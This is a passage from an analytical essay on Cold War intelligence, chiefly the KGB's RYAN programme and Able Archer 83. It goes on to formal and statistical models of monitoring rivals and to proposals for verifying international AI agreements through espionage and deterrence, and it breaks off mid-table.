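But there is much less evidence that RYAN's reports persuaded top Soviet leaders. Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously. Wolf called it a burdensome waste of time, and in 1984 he wrote of "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators. That year the KGB was still looking for "objective" indicators that were hard to manipulate, according to a summary in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on nuclear doctrine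 to the Soviet General Staff, said the KGB exaggerated because it did not understand military affairs. Mastny suspects that officers attached so many caveats to alarming reports that the leaders never had to face a difficult decision. He admits this is hard to prove, but it is one way the cycle could have broken down before it reached the Politburo.

### Able Archer 83

In 1983, NATO's annual Autumn Forge exercises ended with Able Archer, which ran from 7 to 11 November. It was a command-post exercise, so headquarters staff took part without moving armies. They rehearsed how NATO would decide to use nuclear weapons and pass on the order.

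The planners imagined a war that began with fighting in the Middle East. Soviet troops then invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When the strikes failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out nuclear attack.

Soviet and allied intelligence officers had watched Able Archer in earlier years, but some parts of the 1983 series were new. The National Security Archive lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights, and the transfer of command from NATO's permanent war headquarters to an alternate one. The airlift belonged to an earlier exercise in the series, but an observer in Moscow would have seen it and the command transfer as part of the same manoeuvres. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*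 reports that participants several times mistakenly called B-52 flights a "strike". A US Air Force review noted that anyone who intercepted the remark could have drawn conclusions from it.

American officials also tried to make the exercise look less threatening. They knew Soviet leaders were nervous, so President Reagan, Vice-President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of it.

Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland responded by going on heightened alert. British and American intelligence reported that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them and had halted all flights except those collecting intelligence. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in reply, and the Soviet alert ended.

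### What each witness could know

The argument about how dangerous this was depends on a few sources, none of which fully covers both sides. Gordievsky saw messages the KGB sent to London. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate on recent Soviet military and political activities, and six years later the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised it. The National Security Archive and Miles wrote later, with access to documents from the Soviet side.

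| Source | What it drew on | What it could not see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordievsky | KGB messages and colleagues in London | The General Staff and the Politburo | KGB headquarters feared the exercise might hide a real attack |
| US estimate, May 1984 | American intelligence on Soviet forces and some British reporting | Private discussions among Soviet leaders | Soviet leaders saw no danger of imminent war |
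| President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990 | Hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials | Soviet archives, and interviews with Soviet officials | The fear was real, and the 1984 estimate understated the risk |
| National Security Archive, 2018 | KGB speeches kept in Ukraine, Soviet publications, and interviews with Soviet officers | KGB files in Moscow | Fear of a first strike reached the Politburo, but there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent |
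| Miles, 2020 | East German and Czechoslovak archives, some Soviet party records, and interviews | KGB files in Moscow | Soviet leaders did not think the exercise hid an attack |

Gordievsky was a reliable witness to RYAN's existence. The British questioned him 150 times and found no significant inconsistencies, and later documents confirmed much of his account. But his claim about Able Archer depends mainly on his memory of the November telegram. Nobody has found a copy, and KGB officers who were in Washington that week do not remember it. None of the documents he smuggled out connects RYAN with the exercise. The historian Mark Kramer, whom Miles follows, thinks Gordievsky misread reports of unfounded rumours. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff called his story "self-serving falsifications" and said the General Staff would not have told a KGB officer its secrets. If so, Gordievsky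 could have known what KGB headquarters was telling its own people, but not whether the generals were afraid.

The American estimate and the Board's argument contradict each other less than they seem to. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Its main author, Fritz Ermarth, thought the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". The Board argued that some leaders believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead to a sudden attack. A leader could believe this without expecting an attack soon.

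The Board's best criticism was about method. It proposed that analysts weigh each explanation by its probability and by the harm to the United States if they wrongly rejected it. The Board accepted that in 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought propaganda, or a struggle inside the Kremlin, the most likely explanation. But if the fear was real and Washington ignored it, the result might be nuclear war. The agencies should therefore have told the president that the fear might be real, even if they thought it unlikely. This was good advice whether or not the Soviets were close to panic. Perroots had avoided a dangerous response, but the Board pointed out that the officers in charge had acted on instinct, with no guidance on what the Soviet alert might mean.

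### Were Soviet leaders afraid of this exercise?

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared war in general. In June 1983 Andropov told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation. Vitalii Kataev, the defence industry adviser whose papers Podvig later used, remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period", with night shifts at the Central Committee so that someone was always on duty. An American academic with good contacts in Moscow reported in December 1983 that officials there were obsessed with fear of war.

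Some of the alarm was propaganda. At a Politburo meeting in August 1983, Andropov called for coordinated "diplomatic propaganda actions" to stop the American missile deployment. Eight days after Able Archer ended, Ustinov wrote in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, that NATO exercises were "becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish" from preparations for an attack. The National Security Archive treats this, his best-known warning about the exercises, as an admission of alarm. But Ustinov was writing for the public while Moscow was campaigning against the new missiles, so the warning is weak evidence of what he thought in private. The evidence is slightly stronger because a confidential article in the General Staff's journal repeated his point the following February.

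The evidence about Able Archer itself favours Miles. East German military officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance and wrote that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak military's report on it was just over a page long. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, which Miles identifies as the day the exercise moved on to nuclear strikes. Commanders who expected the exercise to hide a real attack would hardly have ended the alert that day.

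Politburo records also suggest that the exercise caused little alarm. The Politburo dealt mainly with domestic business at its meetings on 15 and 24 November. The National Security Archive objects that Andropov was seriously ill and made the important decisions at his hospital bedside. Miles replies that Andropov's security staff remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had met without him in September to discuss the Korean airliner. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member close to Andropov, said the exercise never came to his attention.

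Some Soviet officials later said they had never heard of Able Archer, but they may have known it by another name. Jones points out that Soviet analysts usually called the whole series of exercises Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer, yet he considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

Both sides quote Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces during the exercise. Miles cites his statement that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not preparing a nuclear attack. The National Security Archive quotes the rest of the sentence, in which Yesin said "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. He also recalled that some missile forces went on combat alert and that the Chief of the General Staff was in a protected command post. Such an alert is a normal precaution against an unlikely but disastrous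 event, so it does not show that Yesin's commanders thought an attack was probable or that they were about to strike first.

In 1990 the Board went further than Yesin's account. It concluded that some Soviet forces were "preparing to preempt or counterattack", in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive. The two are very different, because a force preparing to preempt intends to strike first rather than wait to see whether the other side does.

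Newer releases have not settled the question. American documents declassified in 2021 strengthened the case that the alert in Soviet air units was serious, but American records contain only what Western observers saw and inferred. Colom Piella, who had access to more Stasi files, thinks some of the Soviet military activity remains unexplained, but he finds no sign that RYAN caused it. The KGB's central files are still closed. On present evidence, Soviet commanders took precautions during a tense exercise, but their political leaders did not believe an attack was under way.

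### What British intelligence told Reagan

Britain knew about RYAN from early 1983, through Gordievsky and a Czechoslovak intelligence officer. It sent Washington summaries of Gordievsky's reports, but not the full material until after he defected in 1985. Western leaders therefore learned of Soviet fear by spying on the service assigned to detect a Western attack.

Reagan seems to have taken Soviet fear of an attack seriously. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans should tell them "no one here has any intention of doing anything like that". In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow. In March he was still unsure, and asked his ambassador to the Soviet Union whether its leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing". In his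 memoirs he wrote that he had begun to realise that many Soviet officials feared the Americans as "potential aggressors".

It is hard to say how much of this came from British intelligence. Jones, summarising a CIA history, says Gordievsky's reports undoubtedly influenced American attitudes. Colom Piella is more cautious, noting that Reagan's horror of nuclear weapons and his religious beliefs may have mattered too. In October Reagan had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and written that it left him "greatly depressed". In May 1984 he received a formal estimate that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent attack. A month later William Casey, the CIA director, sent him a memorandum by the official responsible for warning, who had collected evidence that they might fear one.

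The reports probably encouraged Reagan to soften his language and seek talks, but they did not lead him to stop any of the weapons that frightened Moscow. The first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in late November 1983, and he continued his missile defence programme.

### When reassuring intelligence failed to reassure

Rainer Rupp spied for East Germany at NATO headquarters in Brussels. After the Cold War, he and other former East German intelligence officers claimed that they had helped save the peace in 1983 by telling Moscow that NATO was not about to attack. Rupp says he received an urgent message during Able Archer asking whether NATO was preparing for war, and replied that it was not. Colom Piella says there is no proof that the message existed.

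Mastny examined the records that the officers had kept to improve their reputation and found nothing to support their claim. The records all described NATO's intentions as aggressive. Miles accepts that Rupp reported no sign of war preparations, but relies on later accounts. The East German military report on the exercise was calm. This shows that officers could recognise a rehearsal, but not that they told Moscow that NATO was peaceful or that Moscow had needed them to say so.

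Long before 1983, a Soviet marshal had used ideology to explain away reassuring intelligence. During the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, the Warsaw Pact moved from a defensive strategy in Europe to an offensive one. The change was hard to justify because Soviet intelligence learned that NATO's plans were strictly defensive. In the spring of 1959 Marshal Ivan Konev, the Pact's supreme commander, told his senior officers that NATO had planned for defence because it wrongly assumed that the socialist countries would attack. He said the socialist countries should therefore plan on the correct assumption that NATO would attack because it was capitalist.

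Konev accepted the intelligence that NATO had defensive plans but argued that NATO's nature would lead it to attack anyway. He had inferred NATO's intentions from its economic system, so no stolen document could have changed his mind. His argument also gave the Pact's leaders the reason they needed for an offensive strategy they had already chosen.

Something similar happened in 1968, when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. Its intelligence services had correctly reported that NATO was not preparing to intervene. Mastny says Soviet commanders still took excessive precautions against an intervention.

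Western spying in 1961 had a better chance of reassuring governments than Soviet spying did in 1983. The missile gap depended on how many missiles the Soviets had, which analysts could work out from photographs of launch sites. Soviet leaders in 1983 wanted to know whether the United States would attack. A spy inside NATO could report that it had no plan to attack that month, but a suspicious reader could reply that the order had not yet come, or that the spy was not among the few who knew about it.

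### Did the fear lead to more weapons?

A government that fears attack may build more weapons, but it can also put its forces on alert, practise for war or look for a settlement. The 1983 scare led to many alerts and exercises. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board listed changes from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s that it attributed to Soviet fear. The Soviet Union and its allies recalled reservists, lengthened military service and held more civil defence exercises. Missile submarines went on shorter notice, and Soviet military intelligence created a new directorate to run secret agents abroad. These steps prepared existing forces and intelligence services, and the Board's summary lists no new missile, bomber or submarine.

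Soviet leaders did plan to add missiles in 1983, but they openly gave NATO's planned deployment as the reason. In January, Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that if NATO deployed its new missiles, the Soviet Union would deploy more of its own, aimed at West Germany. He did not need RYAN to learn about a deployment that NATO had announced and West Germans were protesting in the streets.

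Concern about the military balance was a more likely reason for building weapons than fear of a surprise attack. When the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in the autumn of 1983, they discussed how the West was pulling ahead. Miles found no sign in the East German account of the meeting that the ministers expected NATO to strike first. They worried about the MX and Trident missiles and Reagan's missile defence plan, all of which they could follow in American newspapers and congressional debates.

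The timing also makes RYAN an unlikely cause of the main Soviet programmes of the decade. The Topol mobile missile entered service in 1985, two years after the KGB sent its directive to London, and a new ICBM takes much longer to develop. The effort to make Soviet missiles harder to destroy had begun in the late 1960s.

If RYAN affected what the Soviet Union built, it most plausibly did so through the computer model that the Board described. If the model showed the country falling behind, generals and missile designers could have used that result to ask for more weapons. However, no known Soviet document shows anyone doing so, and Soviet arms makers already had other arguments.

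RYAN also did not stop the Soviet Union from getting rid of weapons. In 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing IIs and the SS-20s. That September, KGB analysts noted the plans to eliminate missiles in one of their regular RYAN reports, whose title still referred to signs of a "Sudden Nuclear Missile Attack". The KGB continued RYAN until late 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

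## What do formal models and statistics say about watching a rival?

In formal models, a government that plans for the worst can buy fewer weapons once it learns that its rival is weak, but not if it learns that the rival is strong. Knowledge can also do harm in these models. Inspections that prove a country is keeping an agreement may expose it to attack, and two competitors who learn they are nearly level may take more risks to win. A statistical study found that countries with spy satellites get into fewer bloody disputes, but it did not measure how many weapons they buy.

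### Building to the top of an estimate

Suppose a government with no missiles decides to match the highest number it thinks its rival might have. It believes the rival has between 20 and 200, so it buys 200. Satellites could have narrowed its estimate to within 10 of the true number. The table shows how much difference that would have made.

| Rival's actual force | Estimate with satellites | Missiles bought without satellites | Missiles bought with satellites |
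|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20–40 | 200 | 40 |
| 190 | 180–200 | 200 | 200 |
| 260 | 250–270 | 200 | 270 |

With satellites, the government buys 160 fewer missiles if the rival is weak, but no fewer if the rival is strong, because the worst case was close to the truth. In the last row, the old estimate was wrong as well as vague, and correcting it leads the government to buy 70 more. The American estimate of September 1961 resembles the first row, and the low forecasts of the later 1960s resemble the last.

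The saving comes entirely from the margin the government adds for safety. If it built to the middle of its estimate, it would buy 110 missiles without satellites. With satellites, if the rival were equally likely to have 30 or 190 missiles, the government would still buy 110 on average. Better intelligence therefore saves the most for governments that add a large margin for the worst case, as American planners did in the 1950s. If the rival follows the same rule and can also count the government's missiles, it now has 40 to match instead of 200.

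The calculation is different for a government that wants to be able to destroy its rival's missiles, because it wants more missiles as it finds more targets. Suppose it wants 50 missiles for retaliation and two more for every enemy launcher it can locate. If it has found 5 of the rival's 30 launchers, it wants 60 missiles. Once satellites find the other 25, it wants 110. The Pentagon calculation that multiplied known Soviet targets by 1.67 worked similarly.

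A government that wants superiority can still make the saving. If it wants twice as many missiles as the rival might have, it would buy 80 instead of 400 once it learned that the rival was weak. The saving disappears when the government sets its total by counting targets, or picks a number for other reasons and sticks to it.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Two rivals could save more by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries often refuse because inspectors would see too much else. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a country can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

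Coe and Vaynman's model has two countries, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each round the monitoring country either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes some costly action, such as attacking or building weapons of its own. The other country decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in weapons. The investment may fail, and the monitoring country may detect it. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both countries can arm.

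Let *t* be the chance that monitoring catches a secret attempt to arm before it succeeds. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency.** *t* must be high enough that cheating does not pay. Call the lowest such level *t*min.
- **Security.** *t* must be low enough that the monitoring country would not do better by using what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race. Call the highest such level *t*max.

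An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

*t*min ≤ *t*max

If the least openness that would satisfy the monitoring country (*t*min) is higher than the most the watched country can safely allow (*t*max), no level of openness works for both.

A simplified version of their condition for honest behaviour, which ignores the discounting of future gains, shows where *t*min comes from:

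[λ + *t*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ *g*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given round, after which everyone can see the new weapons. *S* is the most that the agreement can offer the country for complying, which it loses if caught, and *g* is what it expects to gain from the attempt. Suppose λ is 0.2, *S* is 5 and *g* is 3. The country must then face at least a 60 per cent chance of losing the agreement, which requires *t* to be at least 0.5. If inspections become dangerous only above 0.7, any level between 0.5 and 0.7 works. If they become dangerous above 0.4, the two countries cannot make a deal.

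Weapons that a country can build quickly, or that look like civilian goods, need closer monitoring. So does a complete ban, because a few hidden nuclear weapons matter much more if the limit is zero than if it is a hundred. The danger from inspections depends on what other secrets are nearby. Inspectors checking a ban on producing nuclear material would visit a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases.

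Coe and Vaynman find that, however tempting it was to cheat, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether a country was cheating. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would be caught at once and face the same response as if there had been no agreement. Signing would therefore leave neither side worse off, and both would save money while the agreement held.

Two countries can sign an arms agreement without inspections if their satellites and agents are already likely enough to catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors.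 Britain opposed inspections partly because it did not want other countries to find out that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with the success of SALT I in 1972.

Their model takes the quality of each country's spying as given, so it leaves out part of the problem. A better satellite makes cheating easier to catch, but it also finds targets. According to the Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), a summary of research by Aaron Bateman, American reconnaissance satellites were part of a Pentagon effort to gain an edge over the Soviet Union. An agreement that relies on satellites does not protect the watched country from being targeted. But it would gain nothing by refusing to sign, because the satellites would pass overhead anyway.

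The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles are the best test of the argument, because the countries and weapons stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably track them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. Moscow refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American plants. The United States then proposed inspecting only one missile factory, using a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of the others. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

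But the Soviet leadership had changed as well as the inspection plan. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and the leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

Coe and Vaynman are less convincing on Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors looking for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although he had suspended his programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear inspections. Officials in Washington saw his refusal as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to him. But the United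 States was also trying to overthrow him, so it might not have left him in power even if he had proved he had no weapons.

The arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that it is hard to prove compliance without inviting espionage, but thinks one must first ask why adversaries negotiate at all.

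### Races to be first

Some competitions are about who finishes first rather than who has more. In a race to develop a dangerous technology, a competitor can save time by skipping safety work, and an accident could harm everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this for artificial intelligence, though they say it applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It works as follows:

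1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity". At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

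Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, teams that know nothing choose complete safety. For them, cutting safety would increase the chance of disaster by as much as it increased the chance of winning. When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

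| Capabilities of the two teams | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's strength helps when the teams are far apart, because a middling leader that can see how weak its rival is has no reason to hurry. The same knowledge does harm when the teams are close, because a strong team that would have felt safe learns that it could narrowly lose. In this example the harm outweighs the benefit.

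Whether knowing a rival's capability raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 0.5, so that skipping safety matters more than skill. The formulas then give a 67 per cent chance of disaster when the teams know both capabilities and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one important assumption. In the earlier model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part, since research is unpredictable. Two states compete, and if their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

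P = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

They call *m* the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which *m* is infinite.

For one set of values, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the result depends on whether *m* is above or below about 6. Above 6, the race is more dangerous if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Below 6, the opposite is true.

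The reversal happens because luck changes closely matched states' behaviour more than other states'. When the smallest lead decides the race, two states that know they are level have a strong reason to skip safety work. As luck becomes more important, they gain less by skipping it, and both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability adjusts more slowly. If it is weak, it still expects to be behind and takes risks to catch up. No state has a reason to take risks if luck decides everything.

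Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is usually low early in a field's development and rises as researchers learn what works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and the race became more urgent and secretive.

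The bomb project also shows that a programme may start because of a mistaken fear and continue after the fear has gone. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the subject, as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The Americans kept taking risks with the project even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

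The same objection applies to their account of the missile gap. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it thought it was behind, and that it might not have done so if Moscow had shown its real strength. This may be true of the early orders, but the United States kept ordering missiles after it knew it was ahead. The example also fits the model poorly, because the model is about how carefully states develop a new technology, not how many copies they buy.

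A large gap between competitors may not always be reassuring. In the related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Stafford and others that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that learned it was far behind might then take more risks instead of giving up.

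These race models barely cover spying as a choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat what each state knows as fixed, and suggest that later work should let states decide whether to spy or to reveal what they have. When capabilities are public in their model, each state also knows that the other knows. But a successful spy usually gives one government knowledge that the other doesn't realize it has. American officials were in that position in September 1961, until Gilpatric's speech revealed to Moscow what they knew.

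### Satellites and disputes

Models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not how often governments behave that way. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested the effects of satellites statistically. They used data on pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010, recording which countries had reconnaissance satellites and whether each pair became involved in a militarised dispute with high casualties.

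A pair was less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did. The reduction was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but neither their abstract nor their two articles for general readers give its size.

Early and Gartzke think satellites work mainly by making surprise attacks harder. A country planning an invasion has to gather troops and vehicles in the open, where it knows others can see them. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they add that satellites still work when the target knows about them. A country that discovers someone has broken into its computers can fix the flaw, but it cannot easily hide an army from a satellite.

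The statistics cannot show that satellites caused the difference, because countries with reconnaissance satellites have been unusual, especially in the early decades. The United States and the Soviet Union were by far the strongest military powers, and their nuclear weapons gave other countries a separate reason not to fight them. Early and Gartzke controlled for military and economic power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, and the result held. But researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, and a country able to build a spy satellite probably differs from its neighbours in other ways. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because governments that expect a war have more reason to want satellites. That would make satellites seem less effective at preventing conflict than they are.

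Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that exposure does not always deter an attack. A few weeks earlier, Early and Gartzke had argued in Good Authority, a political science publication, that satellites had deprived Russia of surprise and that the size of the invasion it would now need might make President Putin hesitate. They also noted that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. The satellites did reveal the build-up, and Putin attacked anyway. One war does not refute a statistical tendency, but this was the kind of large, visible attack that, according to the theory, satellites make less likely.

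Even if satellites do prevent disputes, a fall in the number of disputes is weak evidence of how much countries are spending on weapons. Two countries can avoid fighting while they build thousands of weapons, as the superpowers did in the 1960s, when they began watching each other from space. Other research also suggests that military spending and war are only loosely connected. In a 2025 working paper, the economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending deter conflict only modestly.

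To test whether satellites slow arms races, researchers would have to compare the weapons governments ordered before and after they could see a rival's forces. They would also have to separate cases in which the rival proved weaker than expected from those in which it proved stronger, because opposite effects in the two groups could average out to near zero even if satellites had changed every decision.

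## What would carry over to AI rivals that watch each other by espionage?

The United States and China can use satellites to estimate each other's computing power, much as the superpowers counted missile silos. They can learn far less about each other's unreleased AI models. A spy who has enough access to assess a model may also be able to copy or damage it, whereas satellites could only observe missiles. Even so, several researchers include espionage in their plans for preventing a dangerous AI race.

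### Who proposes it

Espionage-based transparency is what a government learns about a rival's programme by spying. Writers on AI treaties took the idea from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compared how governments had checked test bans, non-proliferation treaties, and limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons. The strongest system for each kind of treaty had no known major failure. But all of those systems used inspectors or an international network of sensors as well as each country's own satellites and spies, whereas SALT I relied on satellites and spies alone.

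Baker also describes how spies can help inspectors. Especially before the 1990s, inspectors checking the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Intelligence agencies now give them tips about suspicious sites. For AI, Baker puts most hope in inspections of computer chips, and a government would have to allow those inspections.

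*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers what a government could do without the other side's permission. It uses the treaty term "national technical means" broadly enough to include informers.

| Method | What it might reveal | How a government might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Cooling units, waste heat, deliveries of equipment | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
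| Energy monitoring | Electricity use, and from it a rough figure for computing | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | A surge in chip imports | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites | Keep the project small and closely guarded |

In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work, went further and drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP (calculations), and would allow groups of more than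 16 of Nvidia's common H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, only at monitored sites.

The draft borrows the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's national technical means, and also bans deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on their own analysis, so each would run a separate verification effort.

Scher and colleagues do not think spying would be enough. A determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, but it might miss a few researchers testing a new approach on ordinary hardware. Their draft therefore protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. But each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council that includes the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of itself, so each would rely on its spies more than the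 number of inspections suggests.

Other proposals rely more on secret work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes cyber espionage and human spies among the ways to judge a secret model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have intelligence agencies search for banned research through communications, financial records and people close to the researchers. *The Closing Window* (2026) instead suggests that governments tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. A satellite could easily confirm where a data centre is, but not how capable a model is.

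Most of these proposals come from American and British institutions, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

### Spying in order to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. Each would spy on the other's projects so that it could sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

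Espionage is the lowest step on their escalation ladder. They place the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, above the threshold for covert sabotage. They recommend inspections so that governments would not have to rely on spying alone.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold responded that governments could easily misread what they saw. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might miss a new model design and act too late. He also thinks progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow.

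In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect governments to spy on each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. Another critic, David Abecassis, thought this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

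The Cold War record suggests that even months might be too short for intelligence agencies to catch a recursion. The United States took thirteen months to get from its first satellite film to a corrected missile estimate. Agencies would have to work much faster to catch one that took six months.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the spying will happen anyway, but this does not show that threatening sabotage would make a wrong estimate less dangerous. They summarise a warning in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. In the missile gap years, false reports of hidden Soviet missiles mainly helped the Air Force argue for more missiles of its own, but under MAIM a similar mistake might lead to an attack.

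Two proposals from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, would make accurate estimates less important. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster however AI develops. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In the 1960s, American missiles that could survive an attack likewise made an exact count of Soviet weapons less important.

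### Large data centres are visible

Of the Cold War experience, counting large installations from above carries over best. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite photographs to follow the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site's capacity in H100 equivalents, a measure that divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*).

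| Date | Evidence from the photographs | Estimated capacity |
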